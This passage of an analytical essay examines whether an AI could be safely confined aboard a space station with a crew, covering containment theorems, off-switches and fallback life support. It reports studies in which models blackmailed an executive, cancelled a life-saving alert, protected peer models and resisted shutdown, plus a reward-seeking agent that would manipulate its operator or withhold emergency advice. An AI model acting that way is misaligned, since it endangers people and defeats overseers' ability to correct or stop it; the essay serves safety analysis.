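**Shorter stays.** Replacing the crew after three months would give the AI less time to influence each person, but 14 people would meet it in half a year instead of seven. If each one's risk fell by half, to 2.5%, the chance that somebody gave in would still be 30%, so shorter stays help only if they cut each person's risk by more than half. In the chatbot trial, the extra reliance that came from personal conversations was already 7 points after one week and reached only 10 after four, which isn't encouraging. Rotation would probably do more for morale. The review *Human social isolation and stress* notes that people fared much better in Antarctic summer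 stays of two to five months than in winters of ten to twelve, though daylight and outdoor work may explain some of that. Shorter stays would also require twice as many launches, and crews would know less about the AI's faults.

**Limits on topics.** A developer could restrict the AI to equipment and procedures. Kirk and colleagues' results support this more than they support erasing its memory. The limit would also protect the crew's privacy, but it might deprive a lonely astronaut of some comfort. In the COSMIC pilot, average loneliness scores fell from 40.4 to 36.6 over a mission, but there was no comparison group, so the companion may not have caused the drop. A cautious agency should avoid combining a confidant and a spacewalk guide in one system, as COSMIC does. If it wanted a companion aboard, it could use a separate, simpler model with no role in operations. A separate model could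 also give medical advice, though a doctor on the ground can often do that.

Limiting the length of the AI's replies would also make it less persuasive. Short, slow replies removed the AI's advantage over trained debaters, but it was still as persuasive as a world-class debater. Such limits would keep an astronaut with a failing pump from getting a full answer quickly.

**Logs read on Earth.** If seven people each asked 20 questions a day, a specialist could read all 140 exchanges in under five hours, at two minutes each. A rested reader outside the group might notice that the AI kept suggesting the same unnecessary cable, and outside inspectors could review a sample. But *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* mentions astronauts' documented reluctance to have their emotions monitored, and the SIRIUS researchers left private communications out of their analysis for ethical reasons. Astronauts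 who know Houston reads everything may stop giving the AI information it needs, such as that they skipped a step because they were exhausted. Reading logs is much less intrusive if the AI talks only about equipment, so the two remedies work better together.

It's unclear whether a trained crew would need all this, because nobody appears to have tested whether astronaut training protects people from a persuasive AI over several months. Agencies select astronauts partly for steadiness and teach them to follow checklists and challenge one another, so a figure of 5% may be far too high for them. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments included coaching only for those doing the persuading, and it didn't significantly improve the persuaders' results. A confined crew's resistance depends on its most vulnerable member on a bad day, and two of the Mars-500 crew struggled for much of the mission even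 though the volunteers had also been selected and trained together.

Practice with the particular AI would probably help the crew more than general skill. Hobbs and Li recall a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. Two amateurs with three fairly weak computers won, having trained with their chess programs until they knew where the programs went wrong. Astronauts could train similarly by working through faults on the ground while instructors slipped wrong advice into the AI's answers. This would prepare them for unintentional mistakes, but less well for deliberate deception, because instructors can rehearse only the tricks they have thought of.

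## What do mathematical results on containment show when people are inside?

Rehearsals and two-person rules make a crew harder to persuade, but they don't change what an AI stands to gain from persuading people. One mathematical design tries to remove that gain. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an AI and a human operator sealed in a room together and prove that, under stated assumptions, the AI eventually has no reason to influence anything outside it. This is the closest theoretical match to an AI confined with a crew. A better-known proof from 2021 seems to point the other way. Its conclusion is that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

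### The sealed room

A reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to seize control of whatever supplies its reward and stop people from interfering, because if it could do so, it could collect the maximum reward forever without doing its task. Cohen and colleagues aim to remove this incentive with an agent they call BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is myopic because it chooses its actions only for the reward available in the current session, or *episode*.

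An episode goes as follows:

1. The operator enters the room and starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. The AI prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They do this up to *m* times.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer then fills in every remaining turn with a blank reply and a reward of 0, and only afterwards does the door open. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button.
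4. The AI does nothing more until somebody starts another episode.

While the door is shut, no information gets out. The AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then every reward for that episode is fixed. A plan to take over a power grid could therefore succeed without adding anything to the AI's score.

### How the agent picks its actions

BoMAI keeps a list of *world-models*, programs that predict the operator's next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each starts with a weight, which rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions. At the start of episode *i*, BoMAI uses the model with the greatest weight, ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾, to plan the actions that maximise the expected total reward for that episode alone.

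In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent. The mentor takes over with probability min{1, η × IG}, where IG is the amount the agent expects to learn from the episode and η is a constant. This probability shrinks towards zero because there is only so much to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They use a mentor because an agent that explored by itself might try something irreversible to find out what happens.

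Most of the safety comes from the starting weights the AI gives to different models of its reward. The reward the operator types is stored as a number in the computer's memory, so two models can fit the same history. In one, the AI receives whatever the operator types, and in the other, it receives whatever number the memory later holds. The models make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the memory, but an AI that planned with the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the tampering after he left.

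To favour the operator model, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use:

*w*(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

Here *w*(ν) is the starting weight of model ν, and ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use for predictions during an episode. There is no limit between episodes. A model that keeps track of the outside world while the door is shut should need more cells. Suppose the operator model needs 100 and the memory model 110. If β is ½, the memory model starts with 1/1,024 of the operator model's weight, and evidence can't change that ratio while both models make the same predictions. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalizes a model for the number of internal states in its program, since a program could otherwise use extra states as uncounted memory.

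### What the theorem says

Call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything outside the room that the AI's actions in the same episode could affect. Let μ be the true environment and πʰ the mentor's way of choosing actions. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- μ ∈ M and πʰ ∈ P. The truth is somewhere on the agent's list of possible environments, M, and its list of possible mentors, P.
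- For small enough ε, any model that is not benign, but is within ε of the truth about what follows from the agent's own behaviour, uses more memory than μ.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Then

lim(β→0) P[∃ *i*₀ ∀ *i* > *i*₀: ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign] = 1.

If the penalty on memory is severe enough, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model after some episode *i*₀ is as close to 1 as desired.

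In the proof, the agent's chosen model becomes accurate to within ε with enough experience. If β is small enough, the chosen model also uses no more memory than μ, with probability close to 1. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than μ, so an accurate model that stays within that limit must be benign.

The argument depends heavily on the memory assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and found that successful programs tended to use wider neural networks when the task had more variables. The widths ranged from 8 to 1,600. But the two largest tasks had 24 variables each, and their networks were 400 and 1,600 wide, so width depends on more than the number of variables. Cohen and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

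The theorem also gives no value for *i*₀. For episodes before *i*₀, the paper offers an informal argument that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody could build BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

### What about the operator?

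The theorem doesn't cover what the AI does to the person in the room. Cohen presented a draft in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for good criticism. The computer engineer Wei Dai won one for objecting to the word "benign". He pointed out that the AI will manipulate the operator's mind if doing so earns it the maximum reward. Cohen agreed that "there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator". He used "benign" to mean only that the AI has no goals outside the room.

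His defence is that a deceived operator is not a catastrophe, so people can find the fault and try again. He suggests dividing the room in two and having a second person, whose only power is to end the episode, watch the operator for signs of manipulation. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a similar process for wrong answers, in which a team tests the AI's proposal outside, learns why it failed, and goes back in better able to judge the next one.

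Dai still objected that an operator might leave with harmful but very persuasive ideas and spread them, even though the AI had gained nothing from that. Blocking one form of manipulation after another could also lead people, by trial and error, to a form they couldn't recover from. Cohen replied that a disaster on that scale is unlikely unless something is actively steering towards it. That seems reasonable for the world at large, but it is less reassuring for a crew, because a much smaller mistake can kill seven people.

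Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can choose to do nothing after he leaves. This works for an AI that has only a screen, but one that controls the cabin's air supply could carry out a threat against the crew without the operator's help.

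### Turning a station into the room

The room in the design could be the whole station, or a single sealed cabin that astronauts enter to consult the AI.

| In the paper | Whole station | One sealed cabin |
|---|---|---|
| The door | The hatch of the vehicle that takes the crew home | The cabin door |
| Length of an episode | About six months | An hour or so |
| Episodes in 25 years | About 50 | Tens of thousands |
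| What is inside with the AI | The crew, their air and water, and any robots | One astronaut and a screen |
| Medical emergency | Evacuating the crew ends the episode | The astronaut walks out |
| Crew change | Everybody has to leave before the next episode starts | No effect between sessions |
| Supplies | Cargo and messages arrive during the episode | None needed for an hour |

The whole station is a poor match for the box in the theorem. The theorem rules out a reason for BoMAI to act outside the room, but it could still seek power inside, which is, in the paper's words, "bounded in scope to within the box". That scope covers a person and some clothes in the original setup, but on a station it would include life support.

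The station also can't stay cut off from the outside. The argument depends on the AI's actions not changing anything outside in a way that comes back to affect its reward. A cargo ship packed before the episode began wouldn't create such a loop, because the AI couldn't have influenced its contents. But if the crew request a spare part on the AI's advice, the loop closes when the part arrives two months later, and radio can close it in seconds. By the definition of benign, a station that only sent data down, or only received it, would still prevent the loop, but ground control has to both send and receive data to look after the crew.

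Crew changes cause a similar problem. Crews on the ISS overlap, so when some astronauts go home, others are still aboard and rewarding the AI. What the returning astronauts tell mission control can then affect those who stayed. To follow the design, the agencies would have to end the episode whenever anyone left, or bring everyone home at once and leave the station empty.

A medical emergency is worse, because the design rewards bad advice. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the AI earns more by saying no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the remaining rewards would be zero. Suppose a station's crew can award one point a day for 180 days, and an astronaut falls seriously ill on day 60. If everyone evacuates, the AI loses up to 120 points. Rewards are never negative, so the AI can never gain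 by ending the episode early. It would have a reason to recommend evacuation only if the crew graded that advice before leaving. Dai also proposed letting the operator enter one overall reward at any time, which would remove the incentive to prolong the stay but would still reward the AI for giving whatever answer the operator found most pleasing.

A sealed cabin avoids most of these problems. Based on figures for a larger station, carbon dioxide in a cabin with one astronaut and ten cubic metres of air would take about seven hours to rise from 0.3% to 2%, so a one-hour session needs no ventilation. The rest of the station counts as outside, and the AI has no stake in what happens there.

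But the cabin makes the AI less useful. An astronaut with a failing pump would have to describe it from memory, get advice, and give the AI its reward before leaving to see whether the advice worked. If she waited for the result, the reward would depend on events outside the cabin, and the AI would have a reason to meddle in them. Rewarding it before she leaves removes that reason, but it also means the AI is rewarded for advice that sounds right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general point in the forum discussion that such a system gives answers that look good to a human but may not be good. The astronaut could give it a lower reward in the next episode, but that wouldn't deter the AI, because it picks its actions for the current episode only. She would judge advice better with experience, but the crew may not have time for her to gain it.

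Being in space adds little to the containment of a cabin on a station. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum, two layers of concrete and a cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the whole structure. On Earth, the inner box needs a solid support, and vibrations might carry information along it. They note that a box in orbit would need no support, but this would help only a free-floating capsule, not a cabin attached to a station. They also think a large company could afford to build the box on the ground, where the explosives would not endanger the six other people aboard a station.

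### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, ask a different question. They suppose that people want to run a program *R* on data *D* only if doing so will not harm anyone. That requires a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and always answers correctly. Their proof that no such checker exists takes a few lines:

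1. Suppose Harm exists. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, goes on to harm somebody.
3. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* finishes. So Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) tells us whether *T* finishes on *I*.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell us this for every *T* and *I*. This is the *halting problem*. So Harm cannot exist.

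They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it shows less than their paper's title suggests. They define containment as having a strategy that stops an AI from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The theorem rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. It doesn't rule out blocking everything the AI does, although they say this may also block the benefits. Nor does it rule out a cautious checker that stops every program it can't prove harmless. If harm were defined correctly, such a checker would never pass a harmful program, and its only mistakes would be false alarms.

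A time limit also makes the question decidable. No general method can determine whether a program will ever do something, but running the program in isolation for a million steps shows whether it does so within that limit. For an AI that talks to a crew, the test would have to simulate the crew as well, which is hopeless in practice. That obstacle comes from the difficulty of predicting people rather than from Turing's proof.

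### Verifying one program

Some programs can be verified even though no method works for all of them. For example, it is easy to prove that a program which prints one word and stops will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and mention that engineers use formal verification for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. They reject the approach for superintelligence because it covers only very restricted programs and inputs, whereas an AI that helped with epidemics or poverty would have the state of the world as its input. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about how hard verification would be, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

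Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their result with *busy beavers*, which give reasons for both optimism and doubt about analyzing specific programs. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, measured in internal states, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but specific cases can still be solvable. The five-state case was open when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, with about 40 programs unresolved, and an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. However, people had worked on that case for decades, the six-state record the paper cites runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and a large language model is vastly bigger than either program.

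On a station, though, the developer may not need to verify the AI, because run-time assurance requires a proof only about the monitor that checks the AI's commands. If a small monitor passes on heater settings from 18 to 24 degrees and ignores everything else, engineers can prove that the heater will never receive a setting of 40, whatever the AI sends. The proof does not involve the AI's trillion weights, so the method is compatible with what Alfonseca and colleagues proved. It also does not cover what an astronaut might do to the heater on the AI's advice.

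### RAND's hypothesis

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, start from security engineering, where people rarely expect perfection. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build defences on those limits.

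They illustrate this with two people who exchange a secret message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI gets more capable, the people take their keys offline, block radio signals, and switch to stronger codes. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they use only once. If the coded message is XQWM, one key turns it into STOP and another turns it into WAIT, and every key is equally likely. Even a more intelligent AI couldn't work out which word was sent, because the coded message reveals nothing about the original except its length.

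Ground control could use one-time pads to send the crew instructions that the AI could not decode, as long as the astronauts kept the pads on paper and out of its cameras' view. The AI might still learn the message by asking an astronaut. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a weak point of this kind, but they argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks discovery, and that requiring several people to agree makes it harder still.

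This is a hypothesis about what engineers could achieve, and it still has to be tested. The mathematical limits are secure, but the equipment and habits around them often aren't. An air gap works in principle, but a worm that stole game passwords still got aboard the ISS. Defences that delay an AI and make it easier to catch are worth having if someone is watching and can respond. They help less against an AI that needs to succeed only once, or whose advice looks harmless until somebody acts on it.

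RAND's hypothesis and the impossibility proof can both be true, because Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't offer the general guarantee that Alfonseca and colleagues rule out. The two groups differ over how much reassurance to take from the fact that people already run billions of programs without such a guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

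### What this means for each version

The theory settles very little for an offline assistant. The sealed-room theorem is about an agent that keeps learning from rewards. A language model with fixed weights receives no rewards aboard, and confining the model does not change the tendencies it acquired in training. The assistant can do harm only through what the crew do with its advice, and none of these results covers that. If a developer did let it learn from the crew's ratings, the paper suggests that it would be sensible to keep sessions short and ensure that the AI never loses reward because someone left to get help.

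A station operator gets the most from theory because engineers can prove useful properties of a limiter on a heater or a fan without knowing what the AI is trying to do. The halting problem doesn't prevent such proofs, but they cover only the equipment behind the limiter.

The confined trial most closely resembles the theorem's sealed room, but the theorem helps it least. A station that exchanges messages with Earth doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and fully meeting them would require cutting the crew off from outside contact. Even then, the AI would have no reason to spare the crew, and the theorem's protection would begin only after an unknown number of half-year episodes. To end the trial, the developer would need evidence about the particular system it had sent up, because Alfonseca and colleagues' proof shows that no general test can determine for every AI whether it is harmless.

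## Could the crew switch the AI off and live without it?

No general test can show a developer that an AI is harmless, so a crew needs to be able to stop it on suspicion alone. That requires a switch that the AI doesn't control. Safe shutdown also depends on whether the AI would try to keep people from using the switch, and whether the crew could survive afterwards. Even an AI that stopped the moment anyone asked might leave seven people in serious trouble if it had been running the air system for five months.

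### A switch outside the AI's reach

A model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), which deals with interrupting AI agents, whether anyone can halt a system therefore depends on what the model produces, what that program is allowed to do, and who controls its permissions. A stop button on the AI's own screen is the weakest arrangement because it relies on the software under suspicion to obey it. A hand-operated breaker in the computer's power cable, like the one in Hogan's novel, needs no software.

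The breaker has to cut every power supply to the AI's computer, including any backup battery. It should cut nothing else, since an astronaut would hesitate to throw a switch that also stopped the ventilation fans. No robot that the AI controls should be able to reach the breaker or the wiring behind it.

The AI could still try to talk an astronaut out of switching it off. Any astronaut should therefore be able to switch it off alone, with a two-person rule only for switching it back on. The AI would then have to persuade the whole crew, rather than one member, to leave it on.

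Giving a second AI the job of switching off the first would be a mistake. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz asked seven models to evaluate another model or manage the files that held its weights. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that all seven acted at significant rates to protect the other model from shutdown.

### What models did when someone planned to replace them

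In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. In the best-known one, the model manages a company's email and reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Twelve of the 16 models blackmailed him in more than half of their trials (Alimardani, *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us*).

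In another scenario, as Futurism describes it, the executive is stuck in a server room that is quickly running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Seven of the 16 models canceled the alert in more than half of their trials, and some did so more than 90% of the time.

Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived" and acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), objects that a blackmail test of this kind closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test shows that models can produce such behaviour, but reveals little about how often they would do so in ordinary use. The paper also calls for comparisons with more mundane choices. If a model wavers between two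 desserts when its instructions conflict, its wavering over a shutdown may have nothing to do with survival.

The criticism that the scene looks contrived is fair, but it is weaker aboard a station than in an office. A station's crew lives in a closed space, depends on machines for air, and has few options in an emergency. An AI that shares the crew's work may well learn that people are thinking of turning it off.

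### Has the behaviour fallen since?

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 35 scenes meant to be more realistic, set across seven industries. In each scene, the model was handling two or three routine tasks with no urgent deadline when it came across a threat to its work or its existence, and a chance to do something harmful about it. Each model produced 25 responses to every scene. The rate of harmful choices ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Grok 4.20 at 36.3%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model exceeded 1.3%.

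Newer versions did better in two families. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 7.0% in version 4.5 to 0.2% in version 4.6, and GPT's fell from 12.5% in version 5.4 to 4.2% in version 5.5.

DeepSeek-R1's figure was 79% in the 2025 study and 33.1% in AM-Bench. If both studies tested the same version of the model, the difference comes from the scenes and the scoring, and this difference is larger than the improvement in either family. Lower figures on a new test are therefore weak evidence of better behaviour unless the same test was also run on an older model.

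Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* makes the clearest claim of progress. It reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in the company's test. Training a model on good answers to scenes very similar to the test cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to those answers brought it down to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. That is encouraging because the advice examples are so different from the test that the model can hardly have memorised the answers.

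However, the perfect record starts with Haiku 4.5, which often remarked during the blackmail and murder scenes that it was being tested. Because of these remarks, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real extreme situation, and withheld the full results from its safety report, which the programmer Willison quotes. The scenes are also famous by now. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of two of them in which every model refused to commit corporate espionage, and concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenes.

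The behaviour has become far rarer in Claude models and considerably rarer in OpenAI's, but not in every developer's. Even for Claude, Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own. A developer choosing a model for a station would want results for that particular model from unpublished test scenarios involving a crew and an air supply.

### Asking a model to stop

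In a simpler kind of test, researchers give a model ordinary work and then tell it to stop. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown.

A Google DeepMind team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model went straight on to the next problem, and so allowed its own shutdown, in 7% of 1,000 runs. It did so in 84% of runs when the team warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to allow it. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it did so in 100% of runs, even if it also learned that a newer model would replace it. The team counted any other action as a failure, including a harmless attempt to save work. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance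 better than a drive to survive did.

Others doubt that clear instructions are enough. Palisade also clarified its instructions, and some resistance remained. *The Law of Stop* quotes Schlatter and colleagues, who found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the order to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model that obeys a clear order may still have a reason to stay on, which the order outweighs for now.

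A crew can't wait for this dispute to be settled, and either answer is a problem for them. A frightened astronaut will not word an order as carefully as a researcher would. And even if the AI makes no errors in 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of results. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recorded programming sessions and let the model check a digital signature to verify each request. Across 63,000 trials, seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The researchers also ran smaller trials without the signature check, and in some of those they planted a fake order to stop in the files the model was reading. The table gives the results for the set of tasks with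 the most failures.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a fake order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

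Doubt about who is asking clearly explains much of the failure to comply, since most models complied far more often when they could check. But some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, often on the grounds that the task came first or was nearly finished. In one response, Kimi was told to stop because the budget was running out and treated this as a reason to work faster. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the responses that failed to comply kept issuing commands for the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so a crew that watched only for refusals and requests for delay would miss most of these failures.

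The last column matters on a station too, because an AI that obeys any stop order it finds in a log file could shut down in the middle of a job over a stray line of text. A signing key that only people hold would help with both problems.

These were programming tasks, and nobody's life depended on them. As a rough guide, suppose a crew asks its AI to stop once a week for six months. At a failure rate of 3.6%, the chance of at least one failure in 26 requests is about 61%, and at 0.3% it is about 8%. If the crew can cut the AI's power at a wall breaker, such a failure delays them by a few seconds. It would also be the most useful result the drill could produce.

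### Keeping the crew alive afterwards

A crew that switched off GigaChat or Wukong would lose only some convenience, because conventional software and ground control run their stations. If an AI operated equipment, the crew would have to switch to a simpler fallback mode after turning it off. That mode could be inefficient, but it would have to cover the functions that people cannot do without for long, using either controllers simple enough for engineers to verify or manual operation by the crew.

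| Function | With the AI off | How long the crew can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, pressure and gas alarms | Sensors wired straight to sirens | No time at all |
| Electricity | Simple controllers that charge the batteries and turn the panels to the Sun | Hours |
| Orientation and cooling | Separate conventional software, with fixed pump settings | Usually hours |
| Carbon dioxide removal | Fans at a fixed speed, a scrubber on a timer, absorbent canisters that the crew changes | About three days |
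| Oxygen | Valves that the crew opens by hand | About a week |
| Water | Stored water | As long as the store lasts |
| Schedules, stock lists, experiments | Paper, or a pause | Indefinitely |

The times for carbon dioxide and oxygen assume four people in 400 cubic metres of air. Each person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so with no fresh supply the oxygen level would fall in about eight days from 21% to 16%, where thinking and coordination suffer. Carbon dioxide would reach 2% after only three days, so restarting the scrubber is more urgent than restarting the oxygen supply.

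If a station stores *M* kilograms of oxygen for *n* people, the store lasts

*M* / (0.84 × *n*) days.

A hypothetical store of 100 kilograms of oxygen would last seven people 17 days. Batteries would run out much sooner, because they are normally needed only to carry a station through the half-hour or so of darkness in each orbit. If they held 60 kilowatt-hours and the crew cut consumption to 3 kilowatts, enough for fans, a scrubber, lights and a radio, they would last 20 hours. After that, the remaining oxygen would be of little use unless the solar panels kept working without the AI.

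The crew has to leave while the shortest-lived supply still lasts longer than the trip home. If the batteries have 20 hours left, boarding, undocking and landing take eight, and the crew keeps four in reserve, it has eight hours to restore power before it must go. A fire that the crew can't put out, poisonous air or a leak too fast to seal would leave no time to work out how long it could stay.

The return vehicle is therefore the most important equipment to keep out of the AI's control. It needs its own computer, power and air, and a hatch and docking latches that the crew can release without using the station's systems. Before leaving, the crew should cut the AI's power at the breaker. Otherwise the AI would be left in control of the station with nobody aboard to switch it off.

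### Skills that fade

A fallback mode also works only if the crew remember how to use it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument.

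Astronauts aren't airline pilots, and a simulator session measures people's skill on one day, not how fast it fades. Still, the same pattern would be a problem on a station. A crew whose AI had run the air system for months could probably still open the right valve, but might struggle to work out which one it was. Reading out a checklist in a drill would give them practice at carrying out steps but not at diagnosing the fault, which is the skill that fades.

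A better drill would switch the AI off for a whole day, without notice, and include a fault that the crew had to diagnose. The crew would lose a day's work that month. The drill would test the breaker and the fallback controllers as well as the crew, and it would reveal any equipment that had come to depend on the AI without anyone planning it.

A crew in trouble in low Earth orbit relies mainly on the team of more than 80 experts who support it from the ground. If the AI took over much of the experts' routine work, they would lose practice too.

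### If each side needs the other

Some people instead argue that the more the crew and the AI depend on each other, the safer both are. A computer aboard a station needs people to replace its failed parts, clear its filters and unload its spares. If the AI can't survive without the crew, they reason, it has a reason to keep them alive.

Dependence also creates threats, and who can make them depends on who could manage alone:

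| | The crew can live without the AI | The crew cannot live without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI can run without the crew** | The crew can switch it off; the AI has no need of them | The AI can threaten the crew, who have little to threaten in return |
| **The AI needs the crew for repairs** | The crew can threaten to switch it off or stop maintaining it | Each can ruin the other |

The two threats in the bottom right-hand corner work at different speeds, so the argument is wrong to assume they are equally strong. A crew without scrubbers is in trouble within days, while a computer might run for months before a part fails. That would give the AI the advantage in a standoff, because it could wait longer. The crew's usual way out is to go home, which the AI can't do, so the balance depends heavily on whether the return vehicle works.

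An AI that needed repairs would still not need seven healthy and free people, because one frightened mechanic could replace a circuit board. Better robots could remove even that need, as the drones do in Hogan's novel, so this protection would weaken as the station became better equipped. An AI that needed its crew would also have a reason to keep them from leaving or learning to manage without it.

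Mutual dependence also doesn't prevent mistakes, because an AI that misreads a sensor isn't considering whether it will lose the people who repair it. It deters only an AI with goals that require it to keep running, and a language model that blunders through a task may have no such goals.

The bottom left-hand corner of the table, where the AI needs people but they can manage without it, is much better for the crew. To get there, the crew has to maintain the fallback mode and the spare controllers and keep up the drills, which takes some of the labour the AI was supposed to save. A crew that gives these up to save time moves to the right in the table, towards depending on the AI, probably without noticing.

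### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

A stranger proposal, from Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, would remove the conflict over the switch by giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off, with useful work as its second choice. Conitzer credits earlier versions of the idea to Martin and colleagues and to Goldstein and Robinson.

His design puts the AI behind two barriers, with an off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying ability can get past it. The outer barrier is as strong as engineers can make it. An AI that can pass the inner barrier turns itself off. Otherwise, it settles for the useful work. For example, if developers worry that an AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a web page that shuts it down the first time it visits. On a station, a forbidden network socket could lead only to a relay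 that cuts the AI's power.

Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, provided that four things hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get through the inner barrier.
2. Developers try out an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI does break through and switch itself off at once.
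4. People then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability. Training may produce an AI that delays its shutdown to finish other work. After a shutdown, people may turn the AI back on behind a stronger inner barrier, which defeats the purpose.

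An AI might also get itself shut down in some other way, such as Conitzer's example of blowing up the world. On a smaller scale, an AI that controlled a station's main power supply could switch itself off by cutting power to everything. One that could only talk might discover that frightening the crew is the quickest way to get them to throw the breaker, which would give it a reason to behave badly. Neither problem arises if the AI can easily reach its own switch, but if it always can, it will switch itself off before doing any work.

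Conitzer's most relevant worry for a station is that people could come to rely for their survival on an AI that seeks its own shutdown. The inner barrier might hold for years before the AI gets past it and shuts itself down. Aboard a station, the scrubbers might then stop while everyone is asleep. Such an AI is therefore suitable only for a crew that could already live without it.

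## Who would oversee the arrangement, and would they keep to it in an emergency?

A crew that can live without its AI can switch it off as soon as anyone is worried. Some rules would be harder to keep. For example, the developer might want nobody to leave the station until the trial was over, in case the AI had talked an astronaut into doing something on Earth. This rule is credible only if the people enforcing it would still want to even if people would die as a result. If they wouldn't, the rule does harm, because people will have relied on it when deciding how dangerous an AI to send up.

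### When a sick astronaut has to come home

Suppose the agencies adopt that rule for a six-month trial, and in the third month an astronaut develops an infection that the medicines aboard can't cure.

1. The crew treats her aboard. If she recovers, the trial goes on.
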